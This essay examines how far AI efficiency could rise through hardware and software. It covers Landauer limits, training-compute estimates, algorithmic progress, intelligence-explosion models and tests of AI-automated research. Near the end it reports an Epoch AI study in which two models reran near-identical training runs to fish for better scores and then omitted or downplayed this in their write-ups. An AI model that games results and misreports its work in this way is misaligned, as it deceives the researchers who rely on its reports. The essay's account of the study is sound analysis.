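Gaining all 6.5 orders of magnitude in efficiency would require reversible logic inside every multiplication. The two orders possible with current technology are an engineering limit, and that estimate is more reliable. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the CMOS ceiling is about 120 times Rubin's efficiency in FP8.

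### A human lifetime and a training run

The software estimate is the largest and has the weakest support. It starts by comparing a person with a future model. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years performs about 10²⁴ in total. Forethought assumes that training GPT-6 will take 10²⁹ operations, because it expects the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 to match the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If each operation were as useful in GPT-6 as in a brain, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which accounts for the first five orders of magnitude in the estimate.

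OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about a hundredth of what Forethought assumed. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, an earlier record holder, at about 5 × 10²⁶. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ and forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028.

The assumption failed because OpenAI stopped making each generation about a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead it used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this partly to market pressure, since a larger run would have taken longer. That comparison covers only the final training run. Including experiments,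 OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra reduces the gap between model and person from five orders of magnitude to three. The effect on the total depends on how capable the model is. If GPT-6 Astra is as good as the 10²⁹ model Forethought had in mind, software has already improved a hundredfold, and about 10 orders remain instead of 12. If it is less capable, the original gap may still exist, and confirming that would require a larger model.

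The human side of the comparison is no more certain. Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, puts a lifetime between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations, so the gap could be anywhere from one to five orders of magnitude. A brain also begins life with whatever evolution has built into it, while a model's weights start out random.

### Four to ten orders by judgement

Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways software could learn better than a brain. In a 2025 paper, Tom Davidson and Houlden reached this estimate by listing possible improvements and giving each a range. For example, better data could improve learning "at least 3x and plausibly 300x". Fundamental improvements to the brain's learning method could add another factor of 3 to 30.

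In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader asked why the upper figure for data was 300 rather than 3,000 or 3 million, and said Landauer's bound barely constrains such estimates. Davidson replied that the numbers came from interviewing people about possible gains and having others review the results. He called the range for fundamental improvements "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than his simulation allowed.

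Another reader added up the upper figures and got 14 orders of magnitude, where the paper had 12. Davidson accepted the correction. He and Houlden had already lowered the top of the range to 10, because 12 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. The reader found the high end less extreme, since the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

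Davidson had also argued that gains this large would be unprecedented, because Epoch AI had never confidently found much more than a hundredfold gain at a fixed level of ability. The reader pointed out that this measures how much less computation developers need to match an old model, and that there may be much more room to build a better model with the same computation. Davidson conceded that this weakened his argument.

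Davidson's definition of software includes data, which creates a further problem because much recent progress came from using text that already existed on the internet. AI researchers cannot find another source like it, so they would have to generate data themselves, for example by building practice environments. Davidson considers the lack of careful thought about data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model.

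Better use of existing chips can supply only a small part of the 12 orders of magnitude. A program that uses 10% of a chip's arithmetic capacity can gain at most one order of magnitude from higher utilisation, and nearly all the rest has to come from better ways of learning.

### How fast software has improved

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from the scores of Meta's Llama models, using a relation of this form:

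capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much computation helps, and b rises as software improves. Efficiency is multiplied each year by e^((yearly rise in b) ÷ k). For the first Llama family, b rose by 0.30 a year and k was 0.18, so each year's software improvements had the same effect as using about 5 times as much computation. For the second family, the multiple is 4. A separate calculation based on the quality of the algorithms gives multiples of 8 and 4. At 4 to 8 times a year, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take 13 to 20 years.

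These estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for one of them runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 10. They also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the savings depend on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain over a decade, compared with the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny training run, the gain could be as little as 20-fold. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the move from an older kind of network to the transformer alone gave a 352-fold gain, or 72% of all progress measured on a logarithmic scale.

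This is a problem for forecasts of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If many software gains appear only on larger training runs, researchers with a fixed stock of chips will find fewer of them than the historical record suggests. Most of the measured progress also came from one invention, and nobody knows when another like it will come.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a smaller role to software at the frontier. The computation used for leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements available to all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. Some of that difference comes from secret techniques, which rivals could in principle reproduce without new chips.

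### Why software has no Landauer limit

Landauer's bound applies to any machine that erases a bit, however it is designed. A comparable bound for software would have to hold for every possible program that performs a task, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for a few simple tasks, usually by restricting what the program may do. For most other tasks they rely on conjectures, two of the best known of which were disproved in October 2026.

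3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of n places takes about n³. Decades of work on both problems had produced only slight improvements, so computer scientists hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent. They used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

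*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered. Both problems can be converted into multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product are needed. If the first matrix has N rows and D columns, calculating N² ÷ √D needed entries one at a time takes about N² × √D steps, and calculating the whole product takes about N². The new algorithm takes N² ÷ D^0.063. It follows a 1982 method for multiplying whole matrices but skips the steps that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea on other matrix methods without success.

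The exponents fell to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the change in the first saves 1.6% of the steps, but the extra work in each step would far outweigh that saving, so the result won't make programs run faster yet. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

The new algorithm still shows how weak the evidence for such limits can be. Mathematicians had proved that programs that only compare simple sums of the numbers need about n² steps to solve 3SUM, and that programs that only add and take minimums need n³ steps to find shortest routes. The new algorithm avoids both restrictions by turning the two problems into counting triangles in a network and using ordinary multiplication. The proofs remain correct, just as the law of diffraction did when chip makers printed features smaller than 65 nanometres. A third conjecture, about testing whether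 a logical formula can be true, has not been disproved.

Learning to do science is even further from having a proved minimum, because no one has stated it as a mathematical problem. Cannell's argument that takeoff will be slow because neurons are efficient has the same difficulty. It needs a limit on learning methods, and energy measurements cannot provide one.

Fixed hardware must put some limit on AI capability, because a computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and one of them must be at least as good as all the others. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can be in 2 to the power of 640 billion different states, a number with about 190 billion digits. The argument is sound but useless for forecasting, because we can't tell from it how good the best program would be. Fixed hardware also limits how quickly AI can improve, since each new program takes time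 to train and test.

### From computation to capability

Forecasters usually predict when AI will gain an ability by estimating how much computation it requires and when someone will be able to afford that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines did this with six comparisons to biology. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the report but notes that its estimates of the required computation span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and expresses doubt that the argument reduces uncertainty by much. With training compute growing fivefold a year, an increase of 20 orders of magnitude would take about 29 years.

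Scaling laws describe how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more computation, so a limit on computation also limits ability. The returns diminish steeply. If every tenfold increase in computation cuts the avoidable error by 11%, a trillionfold increase cuts it by about three quarters.

Epoch AI's capability index allows a rough conversion from compute to capability. Since September 2024, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index. Training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and software progress adds 0.6 to 0.9 by the Rosetta Stone estimates, so each order of magnitude of effective compute has corresponded to about 9 to 11 points. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude, a trillionfold increase, would then add roughly 105 to 130 points, or about eight years of progress at the recent rate.

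This conversion is the weakest step in the chain. Before September 2024, the index rose by only 6 points a year, although training compute was already growing about fivefold a year. The rate more than doubled when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the old rate, the same 12 orders of magnitude would add only 45 to 55 points. Alternatively, software may have begun to improve faster while the value of computation stayed the same. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a lower k with faster software progress fits them about as well as a higher k with slower progress.

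Gains on a capability index also do not translate directly into useful work. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, but did worse at tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single rate for converting computation into ability hides these differences, and it becomes less reliable the further a forecaster extends it beyond the data.

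### One software loss, two forecasts

The consequences of mistaking a software loss for a physical limit depend on how fast hardware is growing. Suppose an ability needs a training run of 10²⁹ operations with current methods. GPT-6 Astra used 9.4 × 10²⁶, so the largest run would have to grow 106-fold.

Suppose also that the developer gets only a tenth of what its chips could deliver. Utilisation is 11% where a well-tuned program would reach 44%, and code written for an older chip wastes another factor of 2.5. A forecaster who takes this loss for a property of silicon expects hardware to supply the whole factor of 106. One who knows that programmers can recover it needs only 10.6 from hardware. In both cases

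years = log(growth needed) ÷ log(growth per year)

Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, and treating past growth in training compute as growth in hardware, the dates are:

| Hardware growth per year | Loss treated as physical | Loss treated as recoverable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, the trend since 2020 | August 2029 | March 2028 | 1.4 years |
| 3.6-fold, if runs stop getting longer | Spring 2030 | Summer 2028 | 1.8 years |
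| 2.5-fold, the growth in chip sales | Late 2031 | Spring 2029 | 2.5 years |
| 1.49-fold, if spending stays constant | 2038 | 2032 | 5.8 years |

The recoverable dates assume that programmers fix everything at once. If the work takes two years at a steady pace, the first date moves only from March to May 2028. Both dates in the top row fall after December 2027, when Dettmers expects scaling to be over.

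The slower rows are realistic. Part of the growth in training compute has come from training runs getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Leading companies have also increased their compute faster than the world's chip supply has grown, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI warns in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that once their share is large, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production.

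If money or electricity runs out after another 50-fold increase in hardware, this mistake leads the first forecaster to conclude that the ability is permanently out of reach, while the second still expects it in March 2028 at the current growth rate. The second forecaster makes the opposite and equally serious mistake if the loss comes from something programmers cannot change, such as the speed of the chips' memory, because hardware alone will then never produce the ability he expects.

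### How quickly AI could find the gains

If AI systems do the research, the time it takes to use up the room for better software depends mostly on a number called r. Davidson and Houlden define it as how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. Better software means more or better AI researchers, so in a simple version of their model each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

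times as long as the one before. Forethought's 12 orders are about 40 doublings. If r is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and all 40 take about nine times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and all 40 take about 5,400 times as long as the first. With a first doubling of one month, that is nine months or 450 years.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, so progress could either accelerate or slow down. When progress is accelerating, the distance to the limit matters far less than r. With r at 1.2, lowering the ceiling from 12 orders of magnitude to 10 shortens the time to reach it by about three days. But r should fall as the easy ideas run out, and Davidson thinks there is a good chance it would drop below 1 within 10 orders of magnitude. He and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software alone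 would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

Epoch AI tested whether current models can make the kind of discovery this scenario needs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol's best attempt achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after allowing for slower training, and it appears to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's technique did not help.

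Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly. Sol's write-up left them out entirely. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better but still did not match it, so they also had difficulty carrying out a known idea. This evidence comes from only one method, and Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

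Evidence from inside a leading company suggests faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

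The two findings are compatible because AI can speed up a research team even if it can't replace it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that much of AI research is harder to judge.

Recovery of lost chip time is easy to verify by timing the program. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made one GPU program, part of the protein-folding model AlphaFold, over 15% faster than the best human version. Its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people made some of the deeper contributions, including a new training method that cut the time by 21%. AI may therefore recover a tenfold loss like the one in the two forecasts fairly soon. But most of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude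 would have to come from new learning methods, which Epoch AI's test suggests are much harder for AI to find.
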